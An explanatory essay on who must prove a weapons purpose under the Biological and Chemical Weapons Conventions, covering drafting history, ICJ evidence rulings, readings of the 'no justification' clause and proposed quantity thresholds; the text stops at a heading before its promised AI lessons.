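# Burden of Proof and the "No Justification" Standard in the Biological and Chemical Weapons Treaties, with Lessons for an AI Agreement

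## What do the two treaties ban, and why is purpose hard to prove?

Two treaties outlaw biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It covers living agents, such as anthrax bacteria, and toxins, the poisons that living things make. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It covers poisonous chemicals and the ingredients for making them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had forbidden only the use of such weapons in war, whereas the two later treaties forbid states to make or keep them.

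Both treaties define what they ban mainly by purpose, so the same flask of bacteria can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. When one government suspects another of a violation, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what the bacteria are for. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would probably also make purpose hard to prove, since the chips and data centres it covered would have ordinary uses too.

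The whole BWC is barely half as long as a single article of the CWC, as the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov points out in his introductory note to the BWC (2021) on the United Nations' legal website. The BWC has no inspectors and no system for checking compliance, while the CWC has both, under the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### The operative words

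*Biological Weapons Convention*, a page in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the central articles of the 1972 treaty. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. Paragraph 1 covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, a category that includes prophylactic and protective work. Paragraph 2 covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in armed conflict.

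Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do. In Tuzmukhamedov's reading, protective work can include designing protective gear and filtration systems. The treaty does not define "peaceful", though Article X mentions disease prevention as one example.

Article II(1)(a) of the CWC has a similar shape. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A second condition then limits the exception: it holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent" with the purpose in question. Article II(9) lists the purposes that remain open:

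- industry, farming, research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and other peaceful ends;
- protection against toxic chemicals and against chemical weapons;
- military uses that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

This kind of rule, which lawyers call a general purpose criterion, bans a whole category of items except those held for a permitted purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* pairs it with a "principle of consistency", under which the type and amount of a chemical must fit the peaceful purpose. Chlorine shows why the ban has to depend on purpose, since it heads the OPCW's list of choking agents but waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. The CWC also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but the OPCW notes that they only determine where its verification measures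 apply and do not define a chemical weapon.

### Why the drafters chose a purpose test

The wording goes back to a British working paper of August 1968. British officials thought the Geneva Protocol had many gaps. Many states had never joined it, and others, including Britain, had reserved the right to use chemical and biological weapons against non-parties and violators. The Protocol also didn't ban making them. Britain therefore wanted to ban production as well as use, and to start with biological weapons because governments were less willing to give up chemical ones.

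A ban on production would have interfered with medicine because, the officials wrote, most of the microbes that an army might use were also needed for peaceful work. A list of banned microbes that included anthrax would have outlawed anthrax vaccine research along with anthrax bombs. So they offered three ways to word the ban. It could cover production on a scale with no independent peaceful justification, production for hostile purposes, or production in quantities incompatible with a promise never to wage biological war. The choice affects how hard a violation is to prove, because an outsider can at least try to compare the scale of production with a country's medical needs, whereas hostile purpose depends on what the country's officials intend.

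The same overlap with medicine led Britain to give up on verification. The organisms had medical and veterinary uses, and anyone could grow them quickly and cheaply, even in a makeshift laboratory. Britain thought the choice was between new obligations that nobody could fully check and no new obligations. Instead of inspections, it suggested that United Nations experts might investigate an allegation once the accuser had presented a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to stand if the accused offers no answer.

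Britain turned these ideas into a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. The full text appears in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of an online chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy. The draft used the first of the three wordings and prohibited agents "of types and in quantities that have no independent peaceful justification". A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, "submitting all evidence at its disposal", and suspicions of secret production would go to the Security Council.

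Alva Myrdal of Sweden worried that the draft might not leave room for defence against biological weapons. The British delegate, Ivor Porter, replied on 26 August 1969 that new wording would allow passive defence such as vaccines, but he wanted to limit the exception to measures that reduce an attack's effect on a state's own population (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1969). The 1972 treaty includes the word "protective" but not "independent", and its text does not include Porter's narrow reading.

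At the same meeting, Khallaf of the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time) said that a prohibition without adequate control would remain "purely fictitious". He thought negotiators should look for ways to control some of the stages between developing a weapon and using it. Earlier that month, Japan had proposed that a group of experts study verification. Porter replied that Britain had already studied the matter carefully, that verification in the usual sense was impossible for biological weapons, and that a complaints procedure was the right answer.

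Porter also dropped the 1968 paper's call for civil health authorities to have access to any research that might arouse suspicion, and for that research to be open to international investigation on request. Myrdal still wanted more openness, but by August 1969 the British had concluded that it was a matter for each country's internal rules and too hard to write into a treaty. If the proposal had survived, laboratories would have had to show some of their work before anyone accused them.

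The remaining changes came quickly once the great powers changed their positions. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. In July 1970 Britain accepted an American amendment that added toxins, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*. The Soviet Union had insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it reversed itself and submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone, according to Jenni Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that November that the final text stemmed directly from the Soviet redraft but covered much the same ground as Britain's (Hansard, 1971). The British draft would have banned research aimed at producing weapons, but Article I of the finished treaty begins with development, so its express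 terms don't cover the earliest and most ambiguous work.

One advantage of the purpose test is that it can cover new developments in biotechnology without an amendment. In a 2002 appeal on the misuse of biotechnology, the ICRC described a virus that scientists had built from mail-order gene sequences and an experiment that had accidentally made mousepox more virulent. A 1972 list of banned agents would have included neither. At their 2006 review conference, the BWC's parties reaffirmed that Article I already applies to every agent, natural or artificial, that lacks a peaceful justification.

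### One laboratory, two explanations

A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine against anthrax needs a dangerous strain, because protection against a harmless one would prove little. Its staff grow the bacteria, collect the spores (the hardy resting form, which can survive for years) and keep a stock in a freezer. Later they expose vaccinated animals to a dose that would otherwise kill them. A team working on a weapon would begin with the same strain, cultures and frozen stock, and would also want animal tests. A visitor during these first steps could not tell the two teams apart by looking. Material or equipment that fits both a permitted and a prohibited purpose is an ambiguous holding, and the underlying property is usually called dual use.

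Both treaties mention quantity, the obvious clue to purpose, but it is less useful in biology than in chemistry. A stock of nerve agent does not grow, and a hundred tonnes of it has no believable medical explanation. Bacteria multiply, so a state with one lawful vial and ordinary fermenters could quickly produce a large stock. A small stock of bacteria is therefore weak evidence of peaceful purpose, though a very large one is still good evidence against it.

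An observer can learn more about purpose from the later stages of weapons work. Meselson told the senators that a biological weapon with dependable effects would take a costly, sophisticated effort and an elaborate programme of tests. A spray tank or bomb casing made for spores would also fall under paragraph 2 of Article I, and its design would be evidence of its purpose. But even at these stages there is sometimes an innocent explanation, because people who design filters and detectors also need to know how spores travel through the air.

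The suspected state also has the best evidence, including laboratory notebooks, budgets and orders to staff. The accuser usually relies on satellite pictures, purchase records or a defector's word. That seems a good reason to make the suspected state explain itself. But while it can show that its vaccine project exists, it can hardly prove that no second project is hidden behind it, and full disclosure might expose commercial secrets or gaps in its defences.

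### Four questions inside "burden of proof"

People who ask who bears the burden of proof in such a case are often asking several questions at once, and it helps to separate them.

| Question | Term | In the anthrax case |
|---|---|---|
| Who must come forward with something first? | Burden of production | The accuser shows purchase records, or the laboratory publishes its research plan |
| Who must persuade, and so loses if the fact stays uncertain? | Burden of proof | The accuser must establish a weapons purpose, or the holder a peaceful one |
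| How convincing must the evidence be? | Standard of proof | More likely than not, or something close to certainty |
| What happens to the activity if doubt remains? | Default outcome | The laboratory carries on, or it stops |

The burden of production can shift back and forth while the burden of proof stays with one side. Suppose the accuser carries the burden of proof and produces records of unusually large fermenters. The holder may then have to answer, and refusing will look bad. But if it points to a plausible vaccine programme and the evidence ends up evenly balanced, the accuser still loses.

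The more demanding the standard of proof, the more cases the burden of proof decides. Suppose the evidence leaves an impartial observer 60 per cent confident that the laboratory's purpose is peaceful, and the standard is 90 per cent. If the accuser bears the burden, the accusation fails because the observer is only 40 per cent confident of a weapons purpose. If the holder bears it, the holder fails because 60 per cent confidence in a peaceful purpose is also below the standard. In general, for a standard *s* above one half, the burden decides every case in which the probability of a peaceful purpose lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. That range is 49 to 51 per cent when the standard is 51 per cent, and 10 to 90 per cent when it is 90 per cent. International courts do not usually put numbers on their standards, but the relationship does not depend on exact figures.

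The default outcome is a separate choice from who bears the burden of proof. A treaty could leave the burden with the accuser but still require a pause in the disputed work while experts investigate. It could also put the burden on the holder, but a holder that failed to meet it would face only embarrassment.

Neither Article I of the BWC nor Article II of the CWC contains a rule on who must prove purpose, and their wording supports conflicting answers. In the BWC, the lack of justification is part of the description of what is banned, which suggests that an accuser would have to prove it. But people ordinarily expect a justification to come from whoever needs it, and states dispute whether the phrase "no justification" concerns facts or intentions. In the CWC, the permitted purposes follow the words "except where", and legal systems often require the party relying on an exception to prove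 that it applies. But intention is also part of what makes a chemical a weapon, which suggests that the accuser would have to prove it.

Under Article VI of the BWC, a state that takes a complaint to the Security Council must support it with all possible evidence, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, so the accuser bears the initial burden of production. The treaty sets no standard of proof and creates no body of its own to rule on the complaint. Unless the Security Council acts, the accused laboratory carries on by default.

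States are still negotiating over this gap. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in 2022 the BWC's parties set up a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates have tried out paragraphs on verification that follow the layout of Article I, with one on prohibited activities, one on agents and their quantities, and one on equipment. At its ninth session, the group was still revising the draft of its final report.

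## Who has to prove what when states dispute a fact?

Neither treaty has a rule on who must prove purpose, so the natural place to look is the general law on how states prove facts against each other. Most of that law comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, which hears disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction.

### The party that asserts a fact has to prove it

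In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its side of the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina objected and took the dispute to the ICJ (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). It read a 1975 treaty about the river as precautionary, meaning that states should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. Argentina argued that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill harmless, or at least that both sides carried the burden of proof equally.

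In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ held that whoever asserts a fact must establish it. The court said that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, and it found nothing in the text that divided the burden equally. Ambrus (2012) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* that one reading of the principle does shift the burden in decisions between states. After the pulp mill judgment, though, negotiators who want that result should write the shift into their treaty rather than rely on general language about caution.

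The rule also applies to claims the accused state makes in its defence. In the anthrax example, the accuser must prove the weapons programme it alleges, and a government that cites a vaccine programme in response must prove that it exists. The rule doesn't settle who loses if the purpose of the anthrax stays unclear, because the two treaties don't specify which side has to assert what.

The judges expected the accuser to produce its evidence first, but they added that the accused state should co-operate by providing any evidence it has that could help resolve the dispute. So both sides have some burden of production, even when only one has to persuade the judges.

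Argentina failed to prove that the mill broke the treaty's environmental rules, but it did prove that Uruguay had issued the first permits without informing the joint river commission. The treaty's notice procedure sets a default outcome that doesn't depend on the burden of proof, and *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* describes its steps. A state that plans works on the river must inform the commission, which has 30 days for a first assessment. If the commission does not clear the plan, the neighbour has 180 days to object, and an objection opens another 180 days of negotiation. If the talks fail, the builder may go ahead, but it risks a later judgment ordering it to undo the work or pay damages. The procedure can therefore delay the work for about a year even though the objecting state has the burden of proof.

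### When the accused state controls the evidence

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed through the North Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and another destroyer, *Volage*, struck a second one while towing her. Britain put the casualties at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel.

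In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain accused Albania before the ICJ but hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid the mines itself, since Albania said it had no navy. Britain put more effort into arguing that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, the former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen sailors load mines onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The judges held that this did not prove where the mines had gone, and that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" needed a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

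Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges refused to presume this merely because Albania controlled its own waters. They held that such control does not shift the burden of proof, but does affect what a court will accept as proof. A state that suffers harm inside another's borders often cannot get direct evidence, so the judges allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". They also said that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. But the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

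Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. The Court's experts went to Albania to test whether lookouts could have missed the minelayers. On a moonless night in January 1949, they watched for a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long and very low in the water. From the lookout post at St George's Monastery they could hear it at 1,800 metres, and they sighted it at 570 metres. Albania's later behaviour also counted against it. It protested about the British minesweeping but never about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission immediately.

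The judges held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it had known about the mines and failed to warn the ships. Judge Zoričić thought the inferences were too weak. He pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that a new government with no diplomatic experience might behave oddly for innocent reasons.

In a later case, about an arrest, the judges examined the accused state's records. The authorities in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, detained the Guinean businessman Ahmadou Sadio Diallo on 5 November 1995 to expel him. Both governments agreed he left detention on 10 January 1996. Guinea said he had been held for all 66 days, while Congo said it had released him after two days and rearrested him in January.

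In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2010), the ICJ said that the general rule on proof, which it had restated seven months earlier, was not absolute and that the burden varies with the type of fact. A court cannot generally ask an accuser to prove a negative, such as that officials failed to follow a procedure, but a public authority can usually produce documents to show that it did follow one. For facts like these, "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof".

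Congo's files held one document for Diallo's committal in November and another for his release in January, but nothing for the release and rearrest it claimed had happened in between. The judges therefore accepted Guinea's claim that he had been held continuously for 66 days. They rejected Guinea's claim that Congo had arrested Diallo again on 14 January, because Guinea had no evidence and had earlier given a different date. They also cautioned that a missing document does not always prove a breach, because not every duty normally produces paperwork and records may disappear with time.

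### Grave charges need stronger evidence

Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide in the war of the 1990s, in the first case one state had brought against another under the Genocide Convention (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). According to the ICJ's summary of *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, they required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

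Most of Bosnia's case failed because it did not prove intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities across the country showed this intent. The judges found overwhelming evidence of mass killings, but they held that a pattern proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else, and they were not convinced that this pattern met that test. They found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. They held that Serbia had failed to prevent that genocide but was not responsible for committing it.

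The duty to co-operate did little to help Bosnia. Serbia refused to hand over the full text of certain documents, and the judges twice declined to order unedited copies, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. When Bosnia suggested that the judges could draw their own conclusions from the refusal, they replied only that they had noted the suggestion. The ICJ had treated Britain much as it treated Serbia in the Corfu Channel case, when it asked to see British naval orders, Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion.

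### The secret laboratory in court

Suppose one state accuses another of growing anthrax for weapons in a closed military laboratory, and both agree to take the dispute to the ICJ. The accuser has only photographs and purchase records, and the accused government holds the rest of the evidence.

Under the Corfu Channel judgment, the accuser could rely on inferences. But the inference in that case was easier, because the judges only had to decide whether Albania knew about the mines. Photographs of guards and fermenters are also consistent with a vaccine programme or research on protective gear, so on their own they would leave plenty of room for reasonable doubt.

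The Diallo judgment might help the accuser more, because the judges could expect the government to document what its laboratory does, as they had expected Congo to document a detention. They have also looked for explanations of purpose, as in a 2014 judgment on whaling, when they expected Japan to explain why its catches counted as science. But the case for demanding documents is weaker for a laboratory, because detention normally leaves a paper trail, whereas the BWC does not expressly require a state to record what its bacteria are for. Even convincing records of vaccine work would not rule out a hidden second project.

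The Bosnian judgment favours the accused state. Following it, a court would probably treat an accusation of running a secret biological weapons programme as one of exceptional gravity and require fully conclusive evidence. If the court also applied the judgment's test for patterns of conduct, the accuser would have to show that a laboratory's work could only be for weapons, which is very hard when the equipment is dual-use.

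A rough calculation with invented figures shows how far apart these rules are. Suppose the judges begin by thinking a weapons purpose as likely as not, and the government then refuses to show its notebooks. Suppose also that 90 per cent of governments with a weapons programme would refuse, and so would 45 per cent of innocent ones, to protect defence or commercial secrets. A refusal is then twice as likely from a guilty government as from an innocent one, so the probability of a weapons purpose rises from one half to two thirds. That meets a standard of "more likely than not", but the accuser still loses if the standard is "fully conclusive" and that means something like 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent from the same starting point, a refusal would have to be 19 times as likely from a guilty government, which means that no more than about one innocent government in twenty would refuse.

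A refusal is weak evidence of guilt when innocent states often have secrets to keep. It would be stronger evidence if a treaty required laboratories to keep particular records and show them on request, because an innocent state would then seldom have a good reason to refuse. Trade tribunals use a simpler method and shift the burden to the accused once the accuser has made a prima facie case.

An accuser might also do better with a smaller charge. Britain could not prove that Albania had colluded in laying the mines, but it proved that Albania had known about them and given no warning. Bosnia won on Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, and Argentina won on Uruguay's failure to give proper notice. In the laboratory case, the smaller charge might be a refusal to consult, since Article V of the BWC obliges the parties to consult one another and co-operate in solving problems. That charge would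 be easier to prove, but a judgment on it would not establish what the anthrax was for.

### When each state judges for itself

The laboratory case would probably never reach the ICJ, because the Court has jurisdiction only over states that consent to it, and the BWC has no clause that sends disputes there. In the four cases, Britain and Albania consented by special agreement, Guinea and Congo through general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and the other parties through clauses in the river treaty and the Genocide Convention.

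Without a judge, the burden of proof loses much of its meaning, because nobody has the authority to rule against either side. The two states can keep disagreeing about whether the laboratory makes weapons, and other governments decide whom to believe. The accused state also risks less by continuing its work than a builder on the River Uruguay, whom a court could order to undo the construction.

Judges ask for more evidence when the charge is grave, because a mistaken finding would do great harm to the accused state. But a government that fears an attack may settle for less, because missing a real weapon would be so dangerous. A government that thinks ignoring a real weapons programme would be nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm will want to act whenever it puts the probability of a real programme above 10 per cent, the point at which the expected harms of acting and not acting are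 equal. Evidence far too weak for the ICJ could therefore be enough for a government to impose sanctions or start a weapons programme in response.

Some of the Court's rules still apply between governments outside court. The judges in the Corfu Channel case based the duty to explain on state practice rather than court procedure. A government can therefore ask another for an explanation without suing it, and observers can reasonably hold a bare denial against the state that gives one.

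The absence of a court does not entitle the accuser to collect evidence by force. Britain swept the mines in November 1946 against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, arguing that it had to secure the evidence before anyone removed it. The ICJ unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges called Britain's claimed right "the manifestation of a policy of force" and warned that only the most powerful states could use it. But their only remedy was to declare the violation, and they relied on the mines from that sweep when they found against Albania. A powerful state that suspected a foreign laboratory might well accept a similar reprimand in exchange for the evidence from an unlawful search.

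## Does "no justification" test facts or intentions?

An accuser, whether addressing judges or other governments, first has to know what counts as a violation. Article I(1) of the BWC bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which can plausibly be read in two ways. On the objective reading, the types and quantities must fit a real peaceful need, whatever the government says it intends. An inspector applying this reading would compare the contents of a laboratory's freezer with what its vaccine work requires. On the subjective reading, whether there is a violation depends on the government's purpose.

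The two readings usually give the same answer, because a weapons programme tends to hold more bacteria than vaccine work needs. They differ when a government keeps a small, ordinary-looking stock to grow for weapons later, which breaks the ban only on the subjective reading. They also differ when a government sincerely wants vaccines but, through caution or bad management, holds far more bacteria than it could use, which breaks the ban only on the objective reading.

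### What the words support

The text of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention supports reading "no justification" as a test of facts rather than intentions. The phrase "have no justification" describes types and quantities, and the word "intended" does not appear in the article. The drafting history supports the same reading, because the drafters passed over Britain's 1968 wording about hostile purposes and built on the wording about peaceful justification.

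Governments also have good reason to distrust one another's stated intentions. Christian Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) gives two Soviet examples. In 1973, shortly after signing the BWC, the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat. Outsiders took it for a pharmaceutical enterprise that developed vaccines, but it used military money to develop new biological weapons. Ken Alibek, who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons. If governments cannot tell one another's sincere promises from false ones, it is more practical to judge states by what they hold.

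The subjective reading relies on the word "purposes", since the purpose of a vial of anthrax depends on what its holder plans to do with it. In *The Meaning of "Hostile Purposes" in the BWC*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1999) imagined a state that makes a biological agent to kill or coerce villagers on its own territory. He thought this would obviously be a grave violation, because the purpose is neither protective nor peaceful. The amount needed for one village might be no larger than a vaccine laboratory's stock, in which case comparing quantities would not reveal the violation.

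Meselson objected to a draft definition from the Ad Hoc Group, where BWC parties negotiated a verification protocol during the 1990s. The draft limited "hostile purposes" to harm that one state does inside another. In response, he cited the opening words of Article I, "never in any circumstances", and the preamble, in which the parties promise to "exclude completely the possibility" that anyone will use biological agents as weapons.

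The preamble's aim of excluding "completely" the possibility of use also supports the objective reading. A huge stock leaves that possibility open even if the current government is sincere, because the next one may not be. But nobody can apply "completely" literally, since every vaccine laboratory leaves some possibility of misuse. The preamble is therefore a reason to interpret the ban strictly, but it doesn't settle which reading is right.

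Article I(2) bans weapons and equipment "designed" for hostile use. In Enemark's view, the word refers to how an object was engineered, not to what its user plans to do with it. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if its owner intends to stir paint with it. A lawyer who favours the objective reading can argue from this that the whole article concerns physical things, namely the types and amounts of agents and the design of equipment. An opponent can reply that the drafters mentioned peaceful purposes only in paragraph 1, so purposes must matter there.

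Twenty years later, the CWC's drafters wrote both tests into the treaty, requiring a permitted intention and types and quantities consistent with it. This could mean that the BWC's drafters deliberately left intention out, or that the CWC only made explicit what the older treaty had meant. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) contains a draft definition that copied the CWC's structure for biology, exempting agents "designed for purposes not prohibited by the Convention" if their types and quantities were appropriate. The delegates left it in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on it. Some thought that defining any of Article I's terms would in effect amend the treaty, while others thought verification was impossible without a definition.

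The most sensible interpretation probably combines the two tests, so that a holding breaks the ban if its purpose is hostile or if it exceeds what a peaceful purpose requires. This interpretation gives effect to both "justification" and "purposes" in Article I(1). It also prohibits both a small stock held for hostile use and an enormous stock whose holder sincerely intends only peaceful use. The argument against it is that the CWC's drafters needed two separate conditions to express this rule, and the BWC has only one.

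### When a stock outgrows its stated use

To illustrate an objective test, suppose a laboratory tells other governments that it keeps anthrax to test vaccines. It runs four trials a year, uses 1 gram in each, and wants three years' supply in case a batch fails, so it needs 12 grams.

If the stock grows to 60 grams while the laboratory still runs four trials a year, it would last 15 years, which looks excessive, though a cautious manager might defend it. A stock of 6 kilograms would last 1,500 years, and vaccine testing would no longer explain it.

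The government could still change its story and say that it has started to manufacture vaccine. That might be true, since Enemark points out that making vaccine for thousands of people involves growing the pathogen in large quantities. But a vaccine factory should leave other traces, such as finished doses and production records. The objective reading works best when the holder has to say what the stock is for and how much it expects to need before anyone finds it, because otherwise the holder can choose a use that fits the quantity.

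### The "any justification" loophole

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard guide to interpretation, lawyers give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Lena Raxter's legal comment *A Dangerous Loophole* (2021) argues that because Article I(1) only bans holdings with "no justification", a state can claim that its holding has some justification, however minor, and is therefore lawful. In the vaccine example, the government with 6 kilograms would only have to mention the 4 grams it uses each year.

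Article I(1) requires a justification for quantities as well as types, so the argument goes too far if it lets one small peaceful use justify any amount. That reading would give the words "in quantities" no effect, and lawyers usually avoid interpretations that make words pointless. The government would need to justify all 6 kilograms.

A milder version of the loophole remains, though. The government might call the surplus an emergency reserve, or say that it plans a much larger research programme one day. These are weak reasons, but Article I(1) doesn't specify how good a reason has to be. Similarly, if a laboratory uses one stock for both vaccine research and weapons research, a literal reader could say that the vaccine research justifies the stock, which is hard to reconcile with "never in any circumstances".

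Raxter's remedy is an evolutive interpretation, in which a treaty's meaning can change with its parties' later practice. She surveys national rules on biosafety, which protect people from laboratory accidents, and on biosecurity, which guard against theft and misuse. She argues that this practice has changed the meaning of Article I and that enforcement should change to match.

Laboratory safety rules are weak evidence for such a change. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice counts towards interpretation when states are applying the treaty and their conduct shows that they agree on its meaning. But governments would want safety rules for dangerous pathogens even if the BWC didn't exist. One study that Raxter cites compared guidance from the World Health Organization, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, Singapore and the European Union, which together represent a small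 share of the treaty's parties, of which there were 161 by 2008. The rules also mostly concern how scientists handle a pathogen, whereas Article I concerns whether they have a peaceful reason to hold it. A secret weapons laboratory could follow all of them to protect its own staff.

National laws against biological weapons are better evidence, because states pass them to carry out the treaty, but they don't all support one reading. The United States made biological weapons a crime in 1990, and its statute comes close to the subjective reading by exempting agents, toxins and even delivery systems that people hold for protective or other peaceful purposes. In 2001 Congress added a separate offence of possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not "reasonably" justify. The word "reasonably" would close most of Raxter's loophole, but one country's criminal law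 doesn't show that the BWC's parties agree on that standard. The parties could show agreement more directly by adopting a shared understanding of "justification" at a review conference, just as they used the 2006 conference to confirm that Article I covers artificial agents.

Beard (2007), in *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, is less hopeful about the treaty as a whole. He calls it "fundamentally flawed" and blames compromises that the great powers made for their own security during the Cold War. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* finds that the BWC is strong as a prohibition but gives nobody much power to adjudicate. Even with a better definition, then, each government would still judge its own justification, much as states do under the self-judging security exceptions in some trade treaties.

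### Where each reading puts the burden

Suppose the accuser bears the burden of proof throughout. What it has to prove still varies a great deal.

| Reading of Article I(1) | What the accuser must establish | What can defeat the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | How much the laboratory holds, and that its peaceful work could not need so much | Records of a larger need |
| Subjective | That the government has a hostile purpose | Doubt about what the government intends |
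| Any justification, however small | That the stock has no peaceful use at all | One genuine peaceful use |
| Combined | An excessive quantity or a hostile purpose | An adequate answer on both points |

On the objective reading, proving that the laboratory has 60 grams and needs 12 would establish most of the case for a violation. Once the accuser has shown a large gap between the two amounts, the burden of production would naturally pass to the laboratory. Judges could check whether the quantity was reasonable for the stated aim, much as the ICJ did in the case on Japan's whaling.

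On the subjective reading, the surplus is only evidence of a weapons purpose. Suppose 60 per cent of weapons programmes would have a surplus that large, but so would 20 per cent of innocent laboratories, because their managers are cautious or careless. If the probability of a weapons purpose was 50 per cent before the discovery, it is now 75 per cent. That would not meet the "fully conclusive" standard that the ICJ applied to genocide. The same 48 surplus grams could therefore be enough to prove a violation on one reading but not on the other.

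The literal version of "no justification" is the hardest for an accuser to prove, because the accuser would have to rule out every conceivable peaceful use. In the Diallo case, the ICJ said a court should not generally expect a party to prove this kind of negative.

### The search for thresholds

If negotiators could agree in advance how much of each agent a laboratory needs, an accuser would only have to prove that a laboratory held more than that amount. The Ad Hoc Group tried to reach such an agreement. BWC parties set up the group in September 1994, and it began to negotiate a protocol in July 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*. Under its mandate, it had to consider "objective criteria", including lists of agents and threshold quantities.

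By October 1997 its working draft contained a bracketed formula for the amount of toxin-bearing material that a facility could store for defence work:

*m* = (*b* × *a*) / (*c* × 1000)

Here *m* is the permitted weight in kilograms, *a* is the effective dose in micrograms, *b* is the number of doses the facility may store, and *c* is the concentration in micrograms per millilitre. The draft gave the example of botulinum toxin, with an effective dose of 100 micrograms, 300 permitted doses and a concentration of 10 micrograms per millilitre. The permitted weight would be 3 kilograms, containing only 30 milligrams of toxin. A more dilute preparation could weigh more, because the formula in effect limits the number of doses.

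The hard part is deciding why the limit should be 300 doses rather than 30 or 3,000. The formula can't settle this, because the negotiators were supposed to agree on that number beforehand. Setting *b* therefore still required a judgement about what peaceful work needs.

Opponents of thresholds argued in a footnote that nobody can define a peaceful quantity apart from the circumstances of its use, that a state could hide offensive work behind a defence allowance, and that a small quantity could break the ban if its holder had a hostile purpose. They added that microbes multiply, so a facility below the threshold could exceed it within hours. The vaccine laboratory's 12 grams, for example, would grow to about 6 kilograms in nine doublings. Supporters replied in the same footnote that verification could not work without thresholds, that the mandate expressly mentioned them, and that they would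 not change the scope of Article I.

The Harvard Sussex Program, which studies chemical and biological weapons, makes a related objection in its *Commentary to the Draft Convention*. The program had drafted a treaty that would make individuals criminally liable for work on these weapons. It left out any minimum quantity because it thought a threshold would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately stayed below it.

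These objections are strongest against a threshold that separates lawful from unlawful holdings. Another bracketed proposal in the 1997 draft would have required facilities to declare any holding of more than 5 milligrams of the most poisonous toxins, such as botulinum. A laboratory at the limit in the worked example would have held six times that much. It would have had to declare the toxin, but crossing the threshold would not have made the holding illegal, so the threshold would have shifted only the burden of production. Thresholds also make more sense for toxins, which don't reproduce, and the CWC does set quantity limits for the most dangerous chemicals.

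The negotiators never settled the question. In April 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text whose main elements included mandatory declarations, consultations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected it that year. The American government said the protocol would not improve its ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The negotiations then collapsed.

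### Three American projects

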